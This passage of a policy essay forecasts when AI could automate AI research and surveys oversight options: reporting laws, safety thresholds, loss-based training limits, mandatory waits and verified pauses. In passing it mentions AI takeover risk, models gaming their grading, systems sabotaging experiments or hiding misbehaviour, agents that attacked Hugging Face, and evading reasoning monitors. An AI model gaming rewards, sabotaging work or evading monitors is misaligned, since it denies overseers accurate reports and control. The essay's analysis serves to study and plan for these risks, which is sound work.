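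A working month is about 167 hours, which is 4.2 times as long and takes 2.1 doublings. Six working months, about 1,000 hours, take 4.6 doublings. Counting from mid-September 2026 gives these dates:

| Horizon doubles every | One working month | Six working months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| 196 days | October 2027 | March 2029 |

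The 196-day rate is the average for 2019–2025, and the 131-day rate is the average since 2023. Chan and colleagues put the rate since 2024 at about three months. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete tasks several months long by mid-2028, which is close to the middle row.

Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours instead would move the six-month dates by three months at most. The other assumptions matter more.

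### The trend continues

Nobody has a theory that predicts how fast time horizons should grow, so choosing between the three rates means judging which past period is the best guide to future growth. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It also finds a smaller acceleration of 40% in time horizons from October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of models trained to reason at length and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

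That origin is a reason to expect a slowdown. If a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount 30-fold without buying more chips. Once the share is 30%, it can't repeat that increase. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update METR made to its tests in January 2026, predicts that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In November 2026 the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't yet appeared.

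The scale may also have exaggerated the earlier acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range in 2024. But that can't explain their later rise from about 5 hours to about 40 between November 2025 and September 2026, which was three doublings in ten months.

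The doubling time is fairly insensitive to how METR timed people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

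### Half the time is often enough

A company that wants to replace its engineers with AI needs the AI to succeed far more than half the time. The AI Futures Project therefore based its forecast on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and had to guess how long those tasks must be before coding is automated. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his guess for the required task length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

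That judgement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. By August the group was calling this way of forecasting hugely weak. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an automated coder.

### Test tasks resemble research

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times as long as on METR's tests. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to half as long as on METR's tests.

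If the first ratio still held in September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon on easily checked software tasks would be about 800 hours, or nearly five working months. AI would then be about to pass a six-month horizon on such tasks, yet people still lead most of the research at Anthropic. A six-month horizon on easily checked software evidently isn't enough for AI to lead most of that research.

By contrast, OpenAI's internal figures suggest a horizon of two or three hours on the company's own research tasks at 50% success, and about 12 minutes at the 80% standard that Naam uses.

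### Compute keeps growing

Tadepalli estimates that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. At that share, if compute stopped growing and software continued at the same rate, a 131-day doubling time would lengthen to about 285 days. AI might speed up software research enough to make up some of the loss, but that feedback loop is in dispute, so an extrapolation can't assume it.

### Which assumption matters most?

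The next table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline is a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 that doubles every 131 days.

| Assumption | Date of a six-month horizon |
|---|---|
| Baseline | May 2028 |
| Doubles every 3 months | November 2027 |
| Doubles every 196 days | March 2029 |
| True starting horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter | December 2027 or October 2028 |
| Compute stops growing | April 2030 |
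| Only easily checked software counts | October 2026 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success (2.5 hours) | October 2029 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success (12 minutes) | early 2031 |

The choice of tasks and success rate changes the forecast date most, by more than four years between the earliest and latest rows. The disputed doubling time for horizons, either three months or six and a half, changes it by about 16 months.

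The last row is probably too pessimistic, since some real requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. But it assumes that performance on real research improves as fast as it does on METR's tests. With a 196-day doubling time, the date would be 2033.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors' median forecasts were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of late 2029 for just the first step, fully automated coding.

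In April Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change to new models, METR's revised tests, the lower requirement for automated coding, and a cut in Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

The August update barely changed the dates but added a method that the group preferred, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that the speed AI adds grows exponentially. For example, engineers working at twice their unaided speed would reach three times that unaided speed, then five, then nine, as the added part doubles at equal intervals. The method doesn't require choosing a time horizon, but it depends on knowing how much faster engineers really are, and their own estimates have been unreliable.

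The largest revision came on 10 November. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The whole group now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

The main reason for the revision was METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's internal capability score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The report gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration.

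Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The calculation is roughly 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), where 0.9 is the extra speed and 0.8 is the share of it that METR attributes to AI. On this measure, they say, the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR found a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included other companies' models, and with that figure the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

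They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's help to research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
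| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent, so their apparent agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and several rely on the same METR estimate. The fourth method gives the earlier date if all of the speed-up from AI has happened in the past year.

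The February date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the full model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold or greater speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match this speed-up assumes that the model was right and an unlikely outcome occurred, but the model may have been wrong. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

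Their revision is still a reasonable response to surprising evidence. If AI has progressed 1.7 times as fast, dates in 2027 are much easier to believe than they were in the summer. That estimate is the weakest part of the argument, because the public can't check much of the evidence behind it.

### Clark, OpenAI and Christiano

In 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of over 60% that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes a system that, when told to make a better version of itself, would do so "completely autonomously". He bases his estimate on a technological trend that he thinks will, if anything, speed up.

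Clark's milestone falls under full automation, but a system might meet it without being a superhuman researcher. It could follow a known recipe with more compute and fix whatever broke, which Anthropic says is most of the work between major discoveries. Axios points out that Clark's warnings suit a company that has built its brand on responsibility.

OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, without giving a probability of meeting it. The company has already declared its AI research intern finished, although its agents still fail many tasks that take a few hours. It could similarly declare the researcher finished while people still do a crucial part of the job.

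At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, so they learn to game the grading. A takeover requires both very capable systems and a failure of control, so his statement implies that he thinks such systems could plausibly exist before the end of 2029. His forecast can't be compared directly with a date for automated research because it is about the risk of a takeover, and "high" could mean 20% or 70%.

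### What AI researchers expect

Most people who make these forecasts work on the subject partly because they believe it is urgent. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a somewhat wider group for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

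In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, the researchers answered questions about whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks and remedies were. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

The 25 researchers disagreed about timing and about how clear the path was. Those at frontier developers mostly expected to get there through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought producing ideas was easy and telling the good ones from the bad was the hard part.

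Some interviewees said the two groups disagreed because company researchers had watched one objection after another fail, while academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI. But neither group's opinion is a neutral reading of the evidence, because people who expect an explosion tend to join the companies, the companies have investors to impress, and academics can damage their reputations by talking about an explosion.

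The sample is small and far from random, and the interviews took place before the most striking results of 2026. Seventeen of the researchers also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most useful systems for internal use. If they are right, the public might not learn that AI research had become automated until some time afterwards.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a far larger survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task without help by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation by 2116. The two questions describe fairly similar worlds, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought their answers through carefully. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in a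 similar survey in 2022.

### The case for later dates

Naam argues for later dates on the grounds that forecasters had to rely on benchmarks because nobody had data from real work, and such data now exist. *AI 2027* implied that AI would by now handle tasks more than 100 times as long as those it handles at OpenAI and Google, with both lengths measured at an 80% success rate. He also finds that the length of the tasks AI can handle in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either that scenario or METR's trend would predict.

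He thinks the design of benchmarks biases them towards clear-cut problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly objects that people share the graph to suggest AI may soon replace much of the professional workforce, when it measures software engineering tasks.

The gap might also last, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction. If companies can't train directly for research judgement, it may improve more slowly than all the abilities on the charts. The rejected conference papers and Epoch AI's tests on its own work are consistent with this.

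The crucial disagreement is whether the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing. Naam says it widens every month. Redwood Research found a gap of only two or three times on typical company tasks and said it didn't seem to be growing rapidly. A constant gap delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. With a 131-day doubling time, a threefold gap adds about seven months, and even a 16-fold gap adds only about 17. A widening gap matters much more, because it means the doubling time on real research is longer than the one forecasters are extrapolating.

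Four months of data from one company can't establish which is right. Researchers also give better agents more ambitious work, which could hide progress. But OpenAI could publish the same measurements for several more months, which would help settle the question more than another benchmark would.

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of this kind have a long history of being too early. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

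In a recent example, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonably good arguments that AI would progress very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

*AI 2027*'s predictions have also been too early on average. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that its numerical measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, which would move that period to roughly August 2027 to late 2028.

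Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027, which is soon. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the prediction had been more precise and explains why it will probably turn out to be wrong.

Other forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. Redwood Research had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but later estimated that it was 20 times as long.

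An earlier METR pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, said that if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months "in under a decade". The simple extrapolation now implies that agents will complete tasks of that length in one to three years, though in METR's tests rather than in real projects.

Some mistakes make the forecast dates too early and others make them too late, so a forecaster can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a year. Kokotajlo moved his own dates later after *AI 2027* and then earlier again, the last time by about a year in less than three months. A plan that works only if one of these dates is right to within a year would be unwise.

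## Could governments and companies act in time?

Nobody can predict to within a year when AI will take over AI research, so governments and companies may have to respond at short notice. They would need to notice that progress was accelerating, decide what to do, and enforce the decision. Each step takes time, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress doubles about nine months after AI takes over all the research, and reaches ten times its starting level about seven and a half months later. If extra researchers help much less because they duplicate each other's work (a λ of 0.5 instead of 1.4), that second period lasts about 19 months. This suggests that a government that noticed the acceleration only once the pace had doubled would have roughly 7 to 19 months before progress that once took a year took five weeks.

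The true window could be shorter, since the switch to full automation might cause a sudden jump. A doubling also doesn't prove that the window has started, because AI may already have helped to double Anthropic's pace while people still lead most of its research.

### Which figures would show it coming

The first signs would appear inside companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how far AI has taken over research and development (R&D) and how this affects progress and oversight.

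The share of research that AI does, such as Anthropic's 26% figure, is the most obvious thing to measure, but equal increases in that share don't produce equal increases in speed. Under Amdahl's law, going from 50% to 60% raises the limit on the speed-up from 2 times to 2.5, while going from 89% to 99% raises it from about 9 times to 100. The March paper warns that a single human task, such as setting the direction of research, could slow down all the rest. Automating that task might then accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the measured share.

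The rate at which models become more compute-efficient is a more direct measure of the pace of progress. If AI systems were speeding up research, we would expect a large and sustained increase in that rate. Such an increase wouldn't prove that they were the cause, because better data or larger training runs can also raise efficiency. Companies might also have to train extra models just to measure the rate.

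A third group of measures tracks spending. The capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute. A company that spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If its compute spending triples while its other spending stays the same, the share rises to 90%. The rise could mean that AI agents have taken over work from people, but it could also result from a bigger training run or more expensive chips. To tell which, an observer needs to know how the company divides its compute. If its own research agents use a fast-growing share while customers' use grows slowly, automation is the more likely explanation.

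To measure oversight, companies could also record how much AI influences decisions such as launching a training run, which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and how often those systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour. Looking at all the measures together can reveal problems that no single one would, such as AI gaining influence over major decisions while the number of defects in its work grows.

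Most of these figures describe automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend may become visible only when little time is left. Companies would also collect most of the figures themselves, and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors suggest that outside organisations check the results and that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially.

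### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, is the clearest current law on AI used inside companies. According to Chan and colleagues, each large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also provide a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

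New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, deals mainly with models on the European market. That focus is poorly suited to an intelligence explosion, because a company could keep its best research system to itself for months.

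In their September paper, Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't name the indicators companies must report. SB 53 doesn't name them, so a company can explain at length how it manages internal risk without disclosing how it divides its compute or how fast its algorithms are improving.

One recommendation is for companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover the share of research contributions that come from AI, the rate of efficiency gains, and spending on people, experiments and AI researchers. They would also explain how companies decide to use a new system more widely and what goes wrong when they do. Governments could go further and require independent tests before a company uses a system internally, or station auditors inside the company, much as the US Nuclear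 Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. The strongest rules would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some set level.

Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. In September it published figures on how much of its research is led by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. It also planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The first of them had begun work by November.

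The value of an assessment like METR's depends heavily on the terms of access. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR could also share its overall conclusions about risk freely. Under these terms METR could give a credible warning, but a government acting on it would have to take much of the evidence on trust.

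### What triggers a decision

Chan and colleagues describe the thresholds that the three leading developers' safety frameworks set for AI's contribution to AI research. In the version they quote, AI reaches Anthropic's threshold when it compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework has a level for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

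The companies' planned responses are much less dramatic than the thresholds that trigger them. At its threshold, Google DeepMind recommends strong security. This matters a great deal because it can prevent a rival or a criminal from stealing the model, but it doesn't slow research inside the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework also has a "Critical" level for fully automated AI research, at which the company says it would halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. Anthropic treats its threshold as an early warning.

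It can also take a long time to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's own threshold, but in November Anthropic was still saying this might happen soon. Uncertainty about one company's models had lasted four months, more than half of the shorter window in the worked example.

The companies can largely waive these rules themselves, because they wrote them. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is about a millionth of Anthropic's value, which a 2026 funding round put at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.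 OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one company's carelessness could weaken the rules at another.

### A shared limit on training

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits for every frontier developer, based partly on pre-training loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting new transformative capabilities once loss falls to about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

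The proposal has the advantage of applying to the model regardless of who or what built it, so nobody has to settle how much of the research AI did.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published the company's own loss curve in reply. His main objection is that loss doesn't register what models learn from reinforcement learning after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the paper, gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

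| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Anthropic recorded gains of about 15 points a year for its own models before October 2025, and at that rate 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored lower than o1 and o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, before two more capable models.

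Companies might also respond to a limit in unhelpful ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods, then make a larger jump when the limit was lifted.

Davidmanheim points out a more technical problem. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 260. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.3. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies also test on different text. Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

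A developer could also cheat by building a capable model that predicts ordinary English badly and so stays within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is surely possible, for example, to build an extremely capable model without using the letter "Z". They still think a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and that it could be part of a larger system.

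Kaplan prefers using several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others. Several measures would be harder to game than one number, but they would also give companies more to argue about when they gave conflicting results, which is a problem if companies have only months to decide.

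### Making each round take longer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed directly slowing the loop in which AI is used to improve AI. Under a policy he announced on 30 November, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* notes.

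A compulsory wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If nothing else took any time, a company could fit 26 rounds into a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. If each round made the software 20% better, after a year it would be about 114 times as good with the 14-day wait, 3 times as good with the 60-day wait and twice as good with the 90-day wait. The difference would be smaller in practice, because older models would keep working during the wait, so each round would bring a larger improvement.

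The rule also needs a good definition of a new model. A company might never trigger the wait if it made small post-training updates every week or improved only the tools around an existing model.

Amodei's announcement included a second delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to improve its safeguards. This is some evidence that a company can act quickly on its own. However, six weeks is not very long, and Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it.

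### Why a pause needs verification

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A coordinated pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it, and who judges whether either has happened.

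Without a way to check whether others had stopped, each company would have to worry that a rival was continuing in secret. A company that did so could take the lead, and the most honest participants would lose the most.

Arms control has solved similar problems before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. But missiles need launchers, bases and silos, which inspectors can count. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to hide and that their inputs are general-purpose. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating, and the same chips that answer customers' questions could be switched to training a model.

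Automated research might be even harder to detect than a training run, because much of it consists of running existing models. From outside, running a million AI researchers could look much like serving a million customers. Inspectors would probably need records of what the chips were doing, and companies would resist sharing those with a rival or a foreign government.

Anthropic notes that past verification systems, and the trust they required, took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long. A pause by one company could start immediately, but it would mostly change who was in the lead.

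By November, Amodei was more sceptical of stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and some way of pacing the frontier as a whole. His position is compatible with Anthropic's June offer, which was conditional on a system that doesn't yet exist. But it suggests that nobody should count on the offer being taken up soon.

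### Controls that governments could prepare

Much of the programme in the September paper by Chan and colleagues doesn't need a worldwide pause. A government could let a company expand its automated research only if the company had adequate monitoring, or it could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also require air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, for some tests and uses. This would make it much harder for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face to reach other companies' systems.

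They also want more oversight of the data centres that do automated research. Operators, companies and officials would agree on emergency procedures, including ways to pause particular AI research jobs. A targeted pause could let hospitals and other customers keep the AI services they depend on. It would work only if the operator could tell research from ordinary use, a problem inspectors also face.

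The paper suggests that countries share information about incidents and early warnings, fund research on verification, and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Governments should also say clearly whether and how they would try to deter another country from rapidly expanding automated research, because an ambiguous threat could be dangerous if a rival misread it.

Some researchers think governments must have measures to manage the risks ready in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

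### How fast governments moved in 2026

The US government showed in June that it could act against a particular company almost at once. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a June executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

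Enforcement can be quick when the company is American, the models are already public and an existing law applies. An intelligence explosion would be harder to handle, because a check before release doesn't cover a system that a company uses only for its own research, and taking a model off the market might not stop the company from running it internally. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require testing that covered automated research and loss of control.

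Voluntary agreements took a few months to reach. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. In September, the United States also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't verify anything.

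Legislation is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to take effect, and the governor had already vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

The next table shows how much AI would advance during each of these processes if progress were ten times as fast as it is now.

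| Process | Time | Equivalent at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | nearly 5 months |
| California's usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 5 months |
| US restriction on two Anthropic models | 19 days | 6 months |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 11 weeks | about 2 years |
| California's interval between reports on internal risk | 3 months | 2½ years |
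| SB 53, from introduction to force | about a year | 10 years |

The order of events matters as much as their speed. In the worked example, if a legislature introduced a bill on the day AI took over all AI research and the law came into force a year later, software would become about 13 times as good in the meantime. If the legislature waited five months before starting, software would become about 150 times as good while the bill was going through. If the powers were already in law, officials would only need to decide to use them.

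### Objections to slowing AI down

Chan and colleagues accept that governments might abuse such powers. A badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured, which might give that company the decisive lead that makes a seizure of power possible. The risk of abuse isn't hypothetical. In the June withdrawal, whatever its merits, one department took two leading products off the market without a new law. Published thresholds that apply to every company, and a quick appeal to a court, would reduce that risk but also slow the response.

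Pausing AI research would also delay its benefits. If research were going ten times as fast as today, a two-month pause would put off 20 months' worth of progress at today's pace, perhaps including some in medicine. The real loss would usually be smaller, because clinical trials and factories would not have sped up tenfold. A pause of a few months seems worth this loss if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near as high as many researchers believe. A pause with no agreed way to end it is harder to justify.

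The most difficult objection is that slowing careful companies helps careless ones. Suppose a leading company is four months ahead of a rival and each needs 60 days of work per round, which puts the leader two rounds ahead. If the leader also waits 60 days each round and the rival doesn't, the rival completes two rounds for every one of the leader's and catches up in eight months. The leader's older models would keep working during the wait, so the lead might last somewhat longer. A four-month lead is realistic, since Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about that far behind the best closed ones.

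Amodei proposes combining slower progress at home with export controls on chips and talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. It may have that advantage over China, which has less access to advanced chips. But this helps less with competition among American companies, which only a law or a joint agreement could slow down.

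Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race, and he considers even the company's best practices woefully inadequate.

Some critics doubt the motive for the proposal. Scientific American points out that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Rules written by a leading company could impose costs that smaller competitors can't afford. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules, neither of which would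 obviously benefit Anthropic. The suspicion is a better argument for having someone else set the thresholds and check the figures than for having no thresholds at all.

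## Can risk management wait until such systems exist?

Reporting rules, audits and emergency powers cost money, slow useful work and can be abused. If an intelligence explosion is decades away or never comes, much of that expense and delay will bring no benefit. Governments and companies could instead wait until there are AI systems that might start one, and deal with the danger then.

### Jet engines in the 1920s

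Yann LeCun argues for waiting. In remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. Nobody could have made a jet airliner safe before one had been designed. Engineers made flying safe later, through decades of refinement, and LeCun expects the same of AI. He says mistakes may hurt some people, as they have with cars and aircraft, but won't wipe out humanity. He adds in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

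This is a good argument against very detailed early safety work, which may address the wrong kind of machine. But TIME's editors added a note that aviation's trial and error killed thousands of passengers. The industry could learn from those crashes because each one killed a tiny fraction of the world's population. Trial and error works for AI only if its early accidents are also small enough to learn from.

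LeCun has also used the comparison to argue against regulation. According to CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*, he said that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s. But the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced pilot licences, airworthiness certificates and official accident investigations, 13 years before the first jet flew. All three carried over to jets because none depended on how the engine worked.

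LeCun's conclusion has hardly changed in ten years. In an early 2016 post, reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and put any risk at least a few decades away. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

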